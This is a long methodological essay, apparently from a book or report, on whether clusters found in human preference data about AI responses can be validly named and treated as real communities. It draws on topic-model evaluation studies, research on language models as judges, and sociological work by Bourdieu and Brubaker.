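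A second game tested whether the model had assigned topics to documents sensibly. People read the title and opening sentences of an article and saw four topics, each represented by eight words. Three were the article's most probable topics, and people had to pick out the fourth, an intruder. This was easy for an article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but hard for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. A rater with mixed opinions is similarly hard to place in one cluster.

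The study covered three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, fitted to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid workers did each task. One topic's top words included "taxis" along with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. An analyst reading the list would probably have named the topic "politics" and ignored "taxis".

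Better statistical fit did not make topics easier to understand. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, was usually the best at predicting the words of new documents. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave the actual words a typical probability about 4% higher than the next-best model did. Yet its topics did worst in the word game. The test itself may be part of the reason, since, as Chang and colleagues point out, an intruder from a closely related topic can look as if it belongs. But models with more topics also tended to fit better and make less sense to people. An analyst who adds preference clusters until a criterion such as BIC stops improving may likewise get clusters that nobody can describe.

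### Automated scores and human judgments

Asking people is slow, so developers of topic models adopted automatic *coherence scores*. The most common one measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

The score is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that always appear together. If two words each occur in 1% of short passages and occur together in 0.5%, their score is 0.74. A topic's score combines the scores of all pairs of its top words.

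Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and claimed more coherent topics, and found that none included a systematic human evaluation. They then compared one older model with two neural ones on Wikipedia and newspaper articles, with at least 15 people judging each topic. One neural model clearly had the best automated coherence score. People also found it easier to spot an unrelated word inserted into that model's topics, but when they rated how well the words went together, they favoured the older model.

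To find out how often the scores are misleading, the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Even with the best version of the score, about a fifth of the significant differences did not appear in the human judgments. With the worst version, nearly half did not.

One explanation is that the score favours obscure topics. People knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for two of the models, but in only 70% for the model with the highest score. People also missed intruders when they lacked context. One newspaper topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks", and only 23% of people found the intruder. The topic was good, because it came from property listings, but someone who didn't know that the newspaper printed listings couldn't see the connection.

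Two problems are likely when checking preference clusters. First, entropy and the silhouette coefficient, like the coherence scores used for topic models, are computed from the data and the fitted model, so they cannot establish that a description of a cluster makes sense to anyone. Second, outsiders may fail to understand a cluster even when its members have a good reason for their choices.

### Different starting points, different names

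*Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2016) shows that a topic model, like a mixture model fitted with EM, can also reach different solutions on the same documents when it is fitted from different starting values.

Suppose that opinions about an AI assistant vary smoothly in two unrelated ways, caution and bluntness, and that raters are spread evenly over a rectangular map of the two. Caution covers a range 10% wider than bluntness. K-means with two clusters can stop at a split by caution, which accounts for 41% of the variation between people, or at a split by bluntness, which accounts for 34%, depending on where the two centres start. One analyst would then report "the cautious" and "the permissive", and another "the blunt" and "the gentle". Each cluster in the first report would contain half of each cluster in the second.

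Neither analyst would notice anything wrong, because both pairs of names describe their clusters accurately. So when analysts compare runs from different starting points, they should check which people are grouped together as well as how well each solution fits. They can keep the names if the runs group the same people, but they should report both solutions if the runs fit almost equally well and group people differently. This check takes little effort, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the clusters would recur in another sample.

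### Testing the names

Intruder games test the groupings, but not whether the analyst has named them well. *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) addresses the naming problem. Of the 20 recent topic-model articles it found in leading political science journals, 19 printed lists of words for their topics, and more than half gave readers no other evidence of what the topics meant.

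A topic's word list leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In a set of Facebook posts by US senators, one topic had "health", "care", "access", "affordable" and "services" among its top words. An analyst could call it "healthcare" or "reproductive rights". A finding that women in the Senate write about it more often would mean something different under each name.

Ying and colleagues compared two sets of names for 20 topics. For the careful set, the researchers read the top words and 50 posts per topic. For the cursory set, research assistants saw only the words. A topic that the careful coders called "Student Loan/Debt" became "Economy", and "Equal Pay for Women" became "Working Class". Trained workers then read posts about domestic policy. In one task, they saw the names of a post's three main topics plus an intruder, and had to find the intruder. In the other, they chose the best of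 four names for the post. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in both. The results depended heavily on the wrong answers on offer:

| Task and wrong answers | Careful names | Cursory names |
|---|---|---|
| Find the intruder, another domestic topic | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Find the intruder, a military or foreign topic | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Choose the best name, others all domestic | 78.8% | 71.7% |
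| Choose the best name, others all military or foreign | 96.4% | 91.8% |

The careful names did better than the cursory ones only when the intruder came from a similar subject. Readers can tell that a post about student loans has nothing to do with terrorism, even if its label says "Economy". A company that tests the label "safety-minded" against "enjoys jokes" will therefore get a high score and learn very little. It needs to use closer alternatives, such as "trusts professionals" or "likes detailed answers".

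Letting a crowd choose the names doesn't solve the problem, because Ying and colleagues found that workers who chose names from single documents tended to prefer ones that were too specific for the whole topic. They don't set a passing score for their tests, because difficult texts lower the scores of good models too. The tests are most useful for comparing two sets of names for the same data. A batch of 500 tasks took them a few hours and cost roughly $20 to $60, so cost is not a good reason to skip the tests.

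### What researchers do in practice

These experiments have not produced a common standard. Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond standardization*, reviewed 789 studies published between 2004 and March 2022 and counted 445 differently described ways of validating a topic model. They merged similar ones and dropped the rarest, which left 32, and found no sign that researchers were converging on any combination of them.

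About 54% of the studies inspected the model's own output, for example by judging whether the topics looked plausible. Only 22% compared the topics with outside information such as real events, although that share had grown from about 10% in 2011. The true figures are probably lower, because the review included only papers that used a word such as "valid" or "validation" about their topic model, and so left out papers that named their topics without discussing validation.

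Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues doubt that a single standard for validating topic models is possible. They argue that a topic model has no one correct solution, so researchers should validate it for their own purpose. Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) are more hopeful. *ValiTex* describes the existing guidance as fragmented and offers a shared framework for validating text-based measures.

### Language models as judges

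Developers increasingly use language models instead of people for the intruder games. For example, *S2WTM* (2025), which introduces a new topic model, used GPT-4 to rate the topics and look for intruders. How well this works depends on the task the language model is given.

Ranking whole topic models seems to be the easiest task. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) used a language model to choose which of two topic models described a document better, then converted the choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. These scores agreed strongly with human judges' scores on two collections of text.

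In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison of people and language models on individual topics. They showed people 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and asked them to name it. The same people then rated how well seven new documents fitted the name they had written. Language models did the same tasks, and the best were statistically indistinguishable from a typical human participant.

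Matching a typical person is a weaker recommendation for a language model where people disagree. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. When people rated the fit of Wikipedia articles, alpha was between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the topic model, but for summaries of US bills it was only 0.31 to 0.37. A language model that matches a typical person on the bills matches someone whose ratings other people often contradict. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, found that all five human judges agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and that a language model's agreement with the most common human answer depended heavily on how much the judges agreed with each other.

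Using several language models does not provide several independent opinions. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), models that judged themes in written answers agreed with each other more than with people. A model sometimes rated a theme as completely accurate when people had noticed small mismatches, which a test of labels needs to detect. Rating topics and finding intruders are also not interchangeable tasks. In *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), language models did both, and the two sets of results had correlations of only 0.51 to 0.68 across 90 topic models per collection.

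Newer models may do better, but it is still sensible to use them to screen many candidate labels quickly and to have people do the final test. With preference clusters, a language model may also accept a label because it matches a stereotype, since the model's training data includes many claims about what conservatives or safety advocates want.

### An intruder game for preference clusters

The same games need only small changes to work with preferences. Suppose that an analyst has clustered raters by their choices between pairs of AI responses and wants to call one cluster "the cautious". The analyst first sets aside half of the prompts, and uses only the other half to form the clusters and write the labels. From the prompts set aside, the analyst picks choices that most members of a cluster made and most other raters did not. Judges then see four typical choices of one cluster and one of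 another, without any labels:

| Request | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of a painkiller | Advises asking a pharmacist | States the usual dose |
| Unclear clause in a lease | Suggests seeing a lawyer | Explains the clause |
| Rewiring a socket | Gives the steps | Recommends an electrician |
| Mushroom found in a wood | Says to have an expert check it | Names the likely species |
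| Chest pain after exercise | Urges a medical examination | Lists harmless causes |

The rewiring choice is the intruder. If judges were guessing, each would have a 20% chance of finding it, and the chance that at least five out of ten would find it is about 3%. Judges might still share a misleading hunch about one set, so the analyst needs many sets per cluster. The intruder should also resemble the other choices in subject and length. If it were the only one about politics, judges could find it without noticing anything about caution. As a control, the analyst can divide the raters at random and prepare sets from the two halves in the same way. Judges should find the intruder in those sets close to 20% of the time.

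Judges who find the intruder have recognised a pattern, but they may not agree on what it is. If the other four choices all favour caution and also send the user to a professional, "the cautious" and "people who trust experts" are equally good names for the cluster.

The next task therefore tests the labels. Judges match a shuffled list of labels to sets of typical choices, one set from each cluster. With three clusters, a judge who guesses gets everything right one time in six, so one judge's perfect score is weak evidence that the labels fit. Three judges who guess would all get everything right about once in 216 attempts. Adding a plausible label that belongs to no cluster makes the task harder, because judges can no longer find the last match by elimination.

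Matching still can't separate "the cautious" from "people who trust experts" if every typical choice fits both, so the analyst also has to compare what judges would predict from each label. For example, one response might warn strongly against a medicine, while another reports that most doctors consider it safe. Judges who see only the label "the cautious" should expect members to prefer the first, and judges who see only "people who trust experts" should expect them to prefer the second. The better label is the one that leads judges to predict what members chose. This is similar to the step in *ProxAnn* where people applied the names they had come up with to new documents.

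Another test checks for clusters that the analyst should have merged or split. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, showed philosophy students eight words and asked whether they came from one topic or two. The mixed sets combined a topic with the one most similar to it. Ten students made nearly 4,000 judgments about topics from philosophy of science journals, with half the students doing this task and half finding intruders. As in the earlier studies, topics with high coherence scores were not always the ones in which students found the intruders. With preferences, judges would see eight choices and say whether they came from one cluster or two. If they can't tell two clusters apart, the analyst has no good reason to give them different names.

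All these tests use typical choices, which make a cluster look more uniform than it is. If 70% of members make each of four typical choices, and the choices are independent within the cluster, only 24% of members make all four. The analyst should also show judges the choices of randomly selected real members and ask which label fits. If judges pick the right label for the typical choices but not for real members' choices, the label exaggerates what members have in common.

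Even good results in every test would not support the claim that the clusters are distinct types, because slices of a continuum are also easy to name. If a model splits a smooth population into two classes, as in the second section, judges will easily find a bold choice among four cautious ones, or match "more cautious" and "less cautious" to the right classes.

Failure is also ambiguous, because judges bring their own ideas about which opinions go together. For example, the "idiosyncratic" voters in the American surveys were mostly conservative on abortion and liberal on wages. A judge used to American party politics might mistake the view on wages for an intruder in that cluster, because the people in it combine opinions differently from the parties.

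### People can dispute their label

A topic only has to organise texts. If two topic models divide the same archive in different ways, a historian can use one to find speeches about war and the other to follow changes in style. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues argue that validation should depend on purpose, which is convincing for topic models and for a developer who uses clusters only to predict choices. Their argument doesn't cover a claim that 30% of users value freedom over safety, because that claim is about people, and an equally useful clustering could contradict it.

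Mistakes also have different consequences. If a researcher files a senator's post about student loans under "Economy", the post becomes harder to find. If a company labels users who only wanted shorter answers as people who put freedom before safety, it may give them a model with fewer warnings.

Those users could say so, which gives analysts of preferences a source of evidence that analysts of topic models lack. Whether people recognise themselves in a description also bears on whether they form a community. People can be wrong about their own reasons, so their objections to a label don't automatically refute it. But if an analyst asks only outside judges, the label records what those judges think the members value.

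## What links a cluster to a community outside the data

A label can accurately describe how a cluster's members answered even if they have nothing else in common. To find out whether they do, an analyst needs *external validation*, which means checking the clusters against information that the clustering did not use. Most studies check whether clusters predict new answers or match characteristics such as age and politics. Neither check provides much evidence that a cluster is a community, which requires ties between members, a shared identity or common institutions.

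### How well clusters predict

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much a few clusters reveal about individual raters. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a *value profile*, a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, trained for the task, uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings. To form clusters, the researchers drew 100 profiles at random and searched them for the small set that best predicted everyone's ratings when each rater received the best-fitting profile in the set. They tested the clusters on raters whose answers were not used in training.

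Their measure is *usable information*, the improvement in predictions that comes from knowing something about the rater:

$$I=H(\text{rating}\mid\text{item})-H(\text{rating}\mid\text{item, rater information})$$

Each $H$ is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the rating a person actually chose. Suppose half of all raters find a joke offensive. A model with no information about the raters gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so $H$ is 1 bit. If adding a rater's cluster lets the model give one answer a probability of 80%, and that answer is right 80% of the time, $H$ falls to 0.72 bits and the cluster provides 0.28 bits. This information is "usable" because this kind of model can extract it, though a better model might extract more.

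In DICES, a data set in which 160 people judged the toxicity of chatbot conversations, two clusters kept 60% of the information in the raw ratings. They kept 51% in OpinionQA, a set of survey answers from about 10,000 Americans. With eight clusters, predictions in both data sets were roughly as good as with a separate profile for each person. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most of these raters may fall into very few "modes" of agreement.

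The results are strong evidence for the difference claim, that a single population with noise does not explain the answers, but they are not evidence for distinct types, because slices of a continuum also predict well. In the population without types from the second section, raters' probabilities of picking the cautious response have a single peak at 0.5. Knowing a rater's exact probability provides 0.158 bits of information per choice. Knowing only whether it is above or below 0.5 provides 0.104 bits, or 66% as much, and knowing which of eight equal-width slices it falls in provides 97% as much. A smooth population could therefore produce the same pattern seen in DICES and OpinionQA.

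The profiles for the two DICES clusters also look like opposite ends of one scale. One includes "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other "Sensitivity to potential harm". A habit of rating strictly or leniently could produce the same division.

Clustering worked less well in two other large data sets, though it kept at least 20% of the information. One contains hate speech judgements. The other, ValuePrism, contains moral judgements, but its "raters" are values, rights and duties, so it provides no evidence about groups of people. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge they cannot easily tell whether their method missed the right clusters or whether disagreement in these data has more dimensions.

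Suppose that raters have four unrelated attitudes, that each attitude varies smoothly as in the example above, and that each governs a quarter of the questions. Two clusters that split people by one attitude keep 16% of the information, while eight clusters that split them by three attitudes keep 49%. A data set can therefore be hard to group because people differ in many ways, or easy to group because they differ in one, whether or not there are gaps between people.

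### Clusters that demographics do not explain

In most of these data sets, demographic information helped predict answers much less than value profiles did. Even when the model received all the available characteristics, the gain was generally small and statistically insignificant. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics predicted answers better than value profiles because they included political affiliation. Even there, four profile clusters predicted answers better than a grouping by ideology alone.

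The comparison favours the profiles, because the language model writes them from the person's answers to the same kind of question. Someone's earlier toxicity ratings should predict their next toxicity rating better than their age does. A fairer comparison would use profiles based on a different task, such as an interview about the person's life and moral views.

The link between clusters and demographics differed just as sharply between datasets. In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of self-described liberals, although the algorithm had no access to those descriptions. In a four-cluster solution for DICES, every demographic group was spread almost evenly across the clusters.

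*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* similarly found no significant association between cluster membership and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country among its 348 English-language annotators. The paper measures the strength of each association with Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. The highest value was 0.13, for ethnicity, and the values for gender and age were below 0.07.

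With so few annotators, the test could easily have missed a modest link. For gender, it had an 80% chance of detecting an association only if V was about 0.17 or more. At that strength, the share of women in a typical cluster would differ from one half by about 8 percentage points. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of how people label election-related posts, reports a significant association between ideology and the label "conspiracy" with a V of only 0.06. Its test statistics imply that the analysis used several thousand labels. Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the link, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

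The strongest association in the election study was between ideology and the label "speculation", with a V of 0.27. Politics also stood out in OpinionQA. One reason may be that calling oneself a conservative summarises many of one's opinions, which is not true of giving one's age. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) describes the wider research on annotators' backgrounds as mixed, with some studies reporting significant correlations and others almost none, especially for gender.

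Clusters with no demographic link may reflect no social division at all, or they may reflect something that demographics miss, such as a profession or a moral outlook. Esperanto speakers, for example, come from many countries and age groups, yet they have clubs, congresses and magazines. A demographic link would not show that a cluster is a community either, since people who need reading glasses are mostly over 40 but don't form one.

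The sexism study favours the first interpretation and argues that a demographic grouping would put together annotators who disagree. But its clustering method makes the second at least as plausible. The algorithm grouped annotators by three measures: how often they said yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly they divided their answers between yes and no. The third follows from the first. Two annotators who each called 40% of tweets sexist could share a cluster even if they often chose different tweets. Men and women might disagree about which tweets are sexist without differing much on any of these measures.

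The annotators also worked in groups of six, each labelling a different set of about 57 tweets. If the organisers distributed the tweets at random, chance alone would account for about a sixth of the variation in how often people said yes. This noise would make any real link with demographics look weaker. Comparing annotators only with the others in their group would remove the variation that comes from the tweets. The paper's ethics statement describes a cluster as "how a person labels, not who they are".

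### Travellers or trips

A cluster can match an outside characteristic and still describe a situation instead of a kind of person. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, analysed the choices of 388 Swiss train travellers. Each traveller chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices, and their algorithm gave each cluster its own weights for these values:

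| Main value | Travellers | On business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | 9% | 8% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues emphasise that the share of business travellers was 143% above average in the time cluster, and the share of shoppers was 92% above average in the cost cluster. The time cluster had about 20 business travellers instead of the expected eight, and the cost cluster had about six shoppers instead of the expected three. The shopper result is weak evidence because it involves so few people.

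Even the link with business travel does not show that people who value time form a group. The same person may choose the fastest train on Tuesday, when their employer pays, and the cheapest one on Saturday, when they pay themselves. Each traveller in the data had only one trip purpose, so the study cannot separate the effect of the person from the effect of the trip. Wu and Bodhwani make a related point that social roles may reflect the responsibilities of a situation rather than a stable personal preference. Asking the same people to choose routes for both a business trip and a shopping trip would help separate the two. Travellers who consistently value time should stay in the time cluster for both trips.

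Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of comparisons where these two criteria conflicted, the model could label either route more comfortable. Their one-cluster model explained everyone's choices by comfort alone, and they suspect that this leeway made that possible. Some of the 262 people in the comfort cluster, the largest, may therefore care about something other than comfort.

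The number of clusters is also not evidence that the travellers have three value systems. The algorithm could use any number of clusters up to a maximum, and it used all of them for every maximum from 2 to 12. Three clusters reproduced 84.5% of travellers' choices on average, compared with 80.7% for one. A flexible model that treated all the travellers as a single person, and ignored the three values, reproduced 96.4%. Part of that figure may come from overfitting, since the model seems to have been scored on the same choices it was trained on. But the result suggests that some of the apparent differences between travellers are differences between the routes they saw.

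### Groups on paper

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu examined the same confusion in the study of social class. In *The Social Space and the Genesis of Groups* (1985), he warned against mistaking a class constructed by a sociologist for "an effectively mobilized group". He developed the argument in *What Makes a Social Class?* (1987), which describes society as a space where people's positions depend on how much capital they have, what kind it is, and how both have changed over time. Capital includes education and connections as well as money. People in neighbouring positions live in similar conditions and tend to develop similar tastes and habits.

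A sociologist can divide this space into classes that predict people's behaviour well. Bourdieu called each of these a "class on paper". He thought the space of differences was real, but compared the boundaries between classes to the edge of a cloud or a forest, where the density changes without a sharp line. His view is close to the defence of clusters as approximations, but he adds that the approximation may have social consequences. Similar people are more likely to meet, marry and organise, so a class on paper is a *probable* group.

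The group may never form, because its potential members have competing loyalties. Workers with the same income may feel closer to people of their own religion, nation or trade. In Bourdieu's account, a class forms through political work. Someone has to name it, build organisations and speak on its behalf, and its members have to recognise themselves in that person.

Bourdieu also observed that the more accurate a theoretical class is, the more likely people are to mistake it for a real group. This is a particular risk with preference clusters. When eight profiles predict ratings as well as individual profiles do, the accuracy shows only that the eight summarise the ratings well, but writers may start to describe them as eight communities.

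Bourdieu's own criterion is too narrow for some purposes, since a circle of friends or a village can be a social group without an official spokesperson. Having a spokesperson is also not enough, because anyone can claim to speak for "the cautious". His requirement that members recognise the spokesperson's claim is more useful to an analyst, who can test it by asking them.

The sociologist Rogers Brubaker applied a similar criticism to ethnicity in *Ethnicity without groups* (2003), where he attacked "groupism" and proposed studying categories, ways of thinking and organisational routines without assuming that bounded groups lie behind them. He noted that scholars had become wary of writing about "the working class" as a single thing but still described ethnic groups as entities that act. In a remark quoted by Davis in *Marx's Lost Theory*, he calls groupness "a variable, not a constant".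 A category may therefore become more of a group during a conflict and less of one afterwards, so a survey at one date cannot permanently establish whether it is a group.

Research on preference data often moves from categories to groups in the way Brubaker criticised. Parappan and Henao (2026) do this in *Labels have Human Values*. One version of their method clusters the written reasons behind each rating. They tried between two and six clusters, used GPT-4o to summarise them, and had a psychologist choose the number that gave the most distinct summaries. They call the results "human value groups", but the method clusters individual ratings, so two ratings by the same person can belong to different groups. The clusters may be a useful way to organise reasons, but they can't be communities because their members aren't people.

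### When an opinion becomes an identity

Some social groups form around opinions. In 2007 the psychologists Ana-Maria Bliuc, Craig McGarty and colleagues studied *opinion-based groups*, whose members see a shared opinion as part of who they are. In Romania and Australia, they found that people who identified more strongly with such a group were more willing to take political action for its cause. People who merely hold the same view may not have that commitment.

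Dinkelberg and colleagues use the same term for clusters that an algorithm finds in survey answers, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. In their networks, a link between two respondents means only that their answers are similar, not that they know each other.

One analysis of the 2016 American election survey used ten questions and found two clusters of 1,171 and 1,103 people. About 82% of the Democrats and Republicans were in the cluster where their own party outnumbered the other. That figure makes the discovery look stronger than it is, because the researchers had chosen the questions for their ability to distinguish Democrats from Republicans. The clusters described in the first section also matched party, and that match is better evidence because the eight questions behind them came from an earlier study of political attitudes.

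The two clusters, one mostly Democratic and the other mostly Republican, also contained 796 people (35% of the total) who had not given either party as their own. Even in a country with strong parties, grouping people by similar answers cannot replace asking them which side they are on.

Dinkelberg and colleagues also applied the method where no such identity was available for comparison, to a survey about science and health in more than 140 countries, and reported two opposed groups in five of them. Two clustering algorithms agreed on the placement of 98.5% of respondents in Singapore but only 54% in Cameroon, less than the 59% expected from two unrelated divisions of the same sizes. The Cameroonian groups are therefore too unstable to test as communities. The Singaporean groups are stable across algorithms, but the analysis includes no evidence that people there who distrust scientists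 or charity workers identify with one another.

### Looking for ties

If a cluster is a community, its members should be more closely connected than other people with similar backgrounds. Lv, Tang and Zhang (2025), in *A Cumulative Ordered Spike-and-Slab Prior for Adaptive Dimension Selection*, work with a model that connects ties and answers. It gives each person $i$ a position $z_i$ in a space of one or more dimensions. That position affects both whom the person knows and how they answer question $j$:

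$$\operatorname{logit}P(i\text{ and }h\text{ have a tie})=\alpha_i+\alpha_h+z_i\cdot z_h$$

$$\operatorname{logit}P(i\text{ says yes to }j)=\gamma_j+\beta_j\cdot z_i$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}P$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\alpha_i$ reflects how sociable a person is, $\gamma_j$ how popular a yes answer is, and $\beta_j$ how strongly the answer depends on position. In one dimension, two people with $\alpha=-1.5$ have a tie with probability $1/(1+e^{2})\approx12\%$ if both have position 1, and $1/(1+e^{4})\approx2\%$ if one has position 1 and the other −1.

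Fitting this model would not test the community claim, because the model assumes that ties and answers depend on the same positions. An analyst should first estimate positions from the answers alone and then check whether those positions predict ties. Lv and colleagues also point out that people with similar characteristics may become friends, and that friends may become more similar. A community can form either way, but only the second would explain why its members hold the same opinions.

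Ties between similar people would still not show that the cluster boundary matters. Suppose raters have caution scores from 0 to 100 and the algorithm separates them at 50. Friendships might become rarer as the difference in scores grows, regardless of the boundary. The analyst can compare pairs with the same difference in scores, such as people at 41 and 47 with people at 47 and 53. If friendship depends only on that difference, both kinds of pair will be friends equally often. If friendship is clearly less common between people on opposite sides of 50, that would suggest that people treat the boundary as a social one. The comparison should also match people on where they live and work, since neighbours may both know each other and share opinions.

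Most preference data cannot support this test, because the raters are strangers. Suppose a company draws 1,000 raters at random from 260 million American adults, each of whom knows 600 others. The sample contains about half a million pairs, but only about one pair would know each other. Finding no ties in the sample would not show whether communities exist. The company would have to recruit raters' friends as well, or study a setting such as a workplace or an online forum where ties are already recorded.

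### Recognition, sources and action

An easier test is to show raters descriptions of several clusters, including their own, and ask which fits them best. With three equally appealing descriptions, a rater who guessed would be right a third of the time. People readily accept vague and flattering descriptions, so each one should be specific and about equally favourable. For future work, Sorensen and colleagues suggest a related test that asks people how well represented they feel by their value profiles. They also suggest letting people edit their profiles, since several different values could explain the same ratings.

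Choosing the right description is still weaker evidence than identifying with the group, because someone may agree that they like short answers without feeling any connection to others who do. The researcher should also ask whether raters think of such people as "we", whether they feel criticised when someone criticises them, and whether they knew of the group before the survey. Strong agreement within a cluster would support the claim that it is a community if a cluster of randomly chosen raters, given a similarly worded description, showed little agreement.

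Members of a community may also share institutions, such as newsletters, churches or professional associations. The researcher can look for these in the raters' backgrounds and then check whether the cluster's answers change when one of them takes a new position. Suppose a medical association opposes AI systems giving dosage advice. If a cautious cluster gets its views through that association, its members' answers on dosage should change soon afterwards, and more than those of equally cautious people outside the cluster. A similar change among all cautious people would suggest that they were responding to the news in general.

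Evidence of joint action is the hardest kind to obtain from a panel of raters, and joint action is easily confused with parallel behaviour. Dinkelberg and colleagues cite research in which people who distrusted science during the COVID-19 pandemic complied less with advice on hand-washing and distancing. Thousands of people can skip washing their hands without coordinating, whereas organising a petition, funding a campaign or choosing a representative requires them to act together, or at least to know that others are acting.

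A community does not have to pass every test. Members of a large religious or political movement may never meet most of the others, and a close circle of colleagues may have no name for itself. Ties, identification and shared institutions can each support the claim that a cluster is a community, if they follow the cluster and not just a general similarity of opinion. The rater studies by Sorensen and colleagues and by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured none of these except self-described ideology in OpinionQA. Their results are compatible with communities but offer almost no evidence of previously unknown ones.

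### When a label creates its group

Testing for a community becomes more complicated once an analyst has published the clusters. Bourdieu argued that naming people can help turn a loose collection of individuals into a group. He compared this to a constellation, which exists as a constellation only once someone picks out its stars and names it. His examples include French *cadres*, a category of engineers and managers, and "senior citizens", which he describes as a historical invention that interest groups promoted and the law then recognised.

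The philosopher Ian Hacking described a related process, the *looping effect*, in which people respond to being classified and their responses can change the kind of person the classification describes. For example, a user who learns that an AI company considers them "safety-minded" might start choosing cautious responses to fit the description, or bold ones to reject it.

Publishing a typology does not automatically have this effect. Bourdieu thought naming works best when it draws on similarities that already exist and people with authority repeat the name. His evidence is historical, so it does not show how often a name fails to catch on. Most people may never hear about the clusters in a technical paper. A company that tells users which group they are in, gives each group its own assistant and invites its members to a forum would create much better conditions for a community to form.

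The assistants could also make the groups look further apart than they are. In the sexism study, the researchers trained one language model for each cluster. Annotators in the most lenient cluster had called 21.5% of tweets sexist on average, and those in the strictest had called 63.5% sexist. The models trained only on the preferences of these clusters called 1.5% and 95.3% of tweets sexist. When the training also included examples on which the clusters agreed, the figures were 22.8% and 55.0%. Users who learned about "their" group from the models trained without those examples would get a badly distorted picture of the people in it.

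An experiment could test whether giving raters a label changes their choices. Some raters have a membership probability close to 0.5 for both the cautious cluster and the permissive one, so either label describes them about equally well. The company could tell a random half of these raters that they are closest to the cautious cluster and the other half that they are closest to the permissive one, then ask them all to choose between new responses a month later. If the share of cautious choices has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across raters, about 250 raters in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points.

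Such a difference would also affect how to interpret repeated surveys. Finding the same clusters again after publication normally supports the claim that they recur, but if labels change people's choices, some of that stability could come from the labels. A new survey should therefore include people who have never been told which group they belong to.

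## How to test a set of clusters before relying on it

Suppose a company asks 600 users of its AI assistant to make 20 choices each between a more cautious response and a bolder one. A two-class mixture model sorts these raters into 304 "cautious" people, who pick the cautious response about 70% of the time, and 296 "bold" people, who pick it about 30% of the time. On average, the model gives raters a 94% probability of belonging to their assigned class. The company wants to announce that it has two kinds of users and build an assistant for each. These data and all the results below for the 600 raters are invented.

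### Fixing the claim in advance

An analyst who sees the clusters before deciding how to test them can nearly always find something in their favour. Trying five values of K, two algorithms and three ways of coding the answers produces 30 solutions. If each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the results were independent, at least one would pass 79% of the time. Solutions based on the same answers are not independent, so the real probability is lower, but still well above 5%.

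The company should therefore write down which of the four claims it wants to make, how it will choose K, what it will calculate, and which results would make it give up the claim. Here it wants to make the types claim, that people fall into distinct kinds. Writing down these decisions doesn't test the claim, but it prevents the company from quietly weakening the claim after a failed test, for example by changing "two kinds of user" to "two broad tendencies" and leaving the rest of the announcement unchanged.

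### Simulating a population without types

A one-population simulation shows what the analysis would have produced if there were no types:

1. The analyst fits a single smooth distribution to the real answers. It must reproduce how often people chose each response and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlate.
2. The software draws several hundred artificial data sets from this distribution, each with 600 raters and the same pattern of missing answers as the real data.
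3. The analyst runs the entire procedure on each one, including the choice of K.
4. The analyst compares the real results with the artificial ones.

Preserving the correlations between answers is essential. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes a common alternative: scrambling each variable separately, which for preference data means shuffling the answers to each question among the raters. This keeps the popularity of each answer but destroys every link between a person's answers, so it can only test the difference claim, that a single population with noise does not explain the answers.

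For the 600 raters, the average correlation between two answers is 0.2. The table shows how many raters made a given number of cautious choices, with rounded averages for the artificial data:

| Cautious choices | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13–16 | 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 600 raters | 61 | 139 | 196 | 143 | 61 |
| Scrambled answers | 1 | 78 | 442 | 78 | 1 |
| One smooth population | 64 | 135 | 202 | 135 | 64 |
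| Two equal types | 46 | 205 | 96 | 205 | 46 |

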